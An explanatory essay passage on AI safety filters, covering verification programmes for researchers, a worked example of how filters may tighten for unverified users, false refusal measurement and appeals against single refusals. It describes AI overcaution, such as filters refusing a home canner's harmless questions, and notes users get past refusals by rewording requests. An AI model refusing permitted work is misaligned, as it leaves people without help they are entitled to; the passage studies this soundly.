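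Anthropic announced in a post about support for researchers that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was developing with the US government. Researchers can now apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval under the separate security scheme doesn't count towards it, because that scheme relaxes only the security filters.

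None of these programmes would help the home canner, who has no professional credentials and shouldn't need them to ask about beans. They could make things harder for people like her. Suppose a service receives 1,000 borderline requests, 100 of them harmful, and verified professionals account for 600 of the harmless ones. Once those professionals have their own access, 100 of the remaining 400 requests are harmful, so the harmful share rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The company might then tighten the filter for everyone else.

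Verified accounts could also improve the data. When a filter blocks a vetted defender doing approved work, the block is very likely a mistake, so the company could estimate this group's false refusal rate without guessing at anyone's motives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a figure. It would be a poor guide to the rate for amateurs, who ask different questions and word them differently.

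### Appealing a single refusal

Most appeals at AI companies concern banned accounts, but some verified users can challenge an individual block. In a letter to a customer in its security programme, Anthropic (2026) described a form for reporting suspected false positives. The customer must first confirm that the account details are correct and that its approval covers the work. Staff then review the block and use the report to refine the safeguards.

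An appeal against a refusal is more useful to the company than a reworded request because it preserves the original wording and adds the user's explanation. A reviewer then decides whether the filter was wrong, and the company can use the result as a labelled example when it retrains the classifier. Someone trying to evade the filter gains little from appealing, since a person has to approve the request and the account is on record.

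Appeals take time, and they miss people who give up without complaining. Few users will fill in a form and wait for a review if they can get an answer in ten seconds by changing a few words. A button on the refusal notice would probably bring in more reports, particularly if it let users send their original wording for review and keep working in the meantime.
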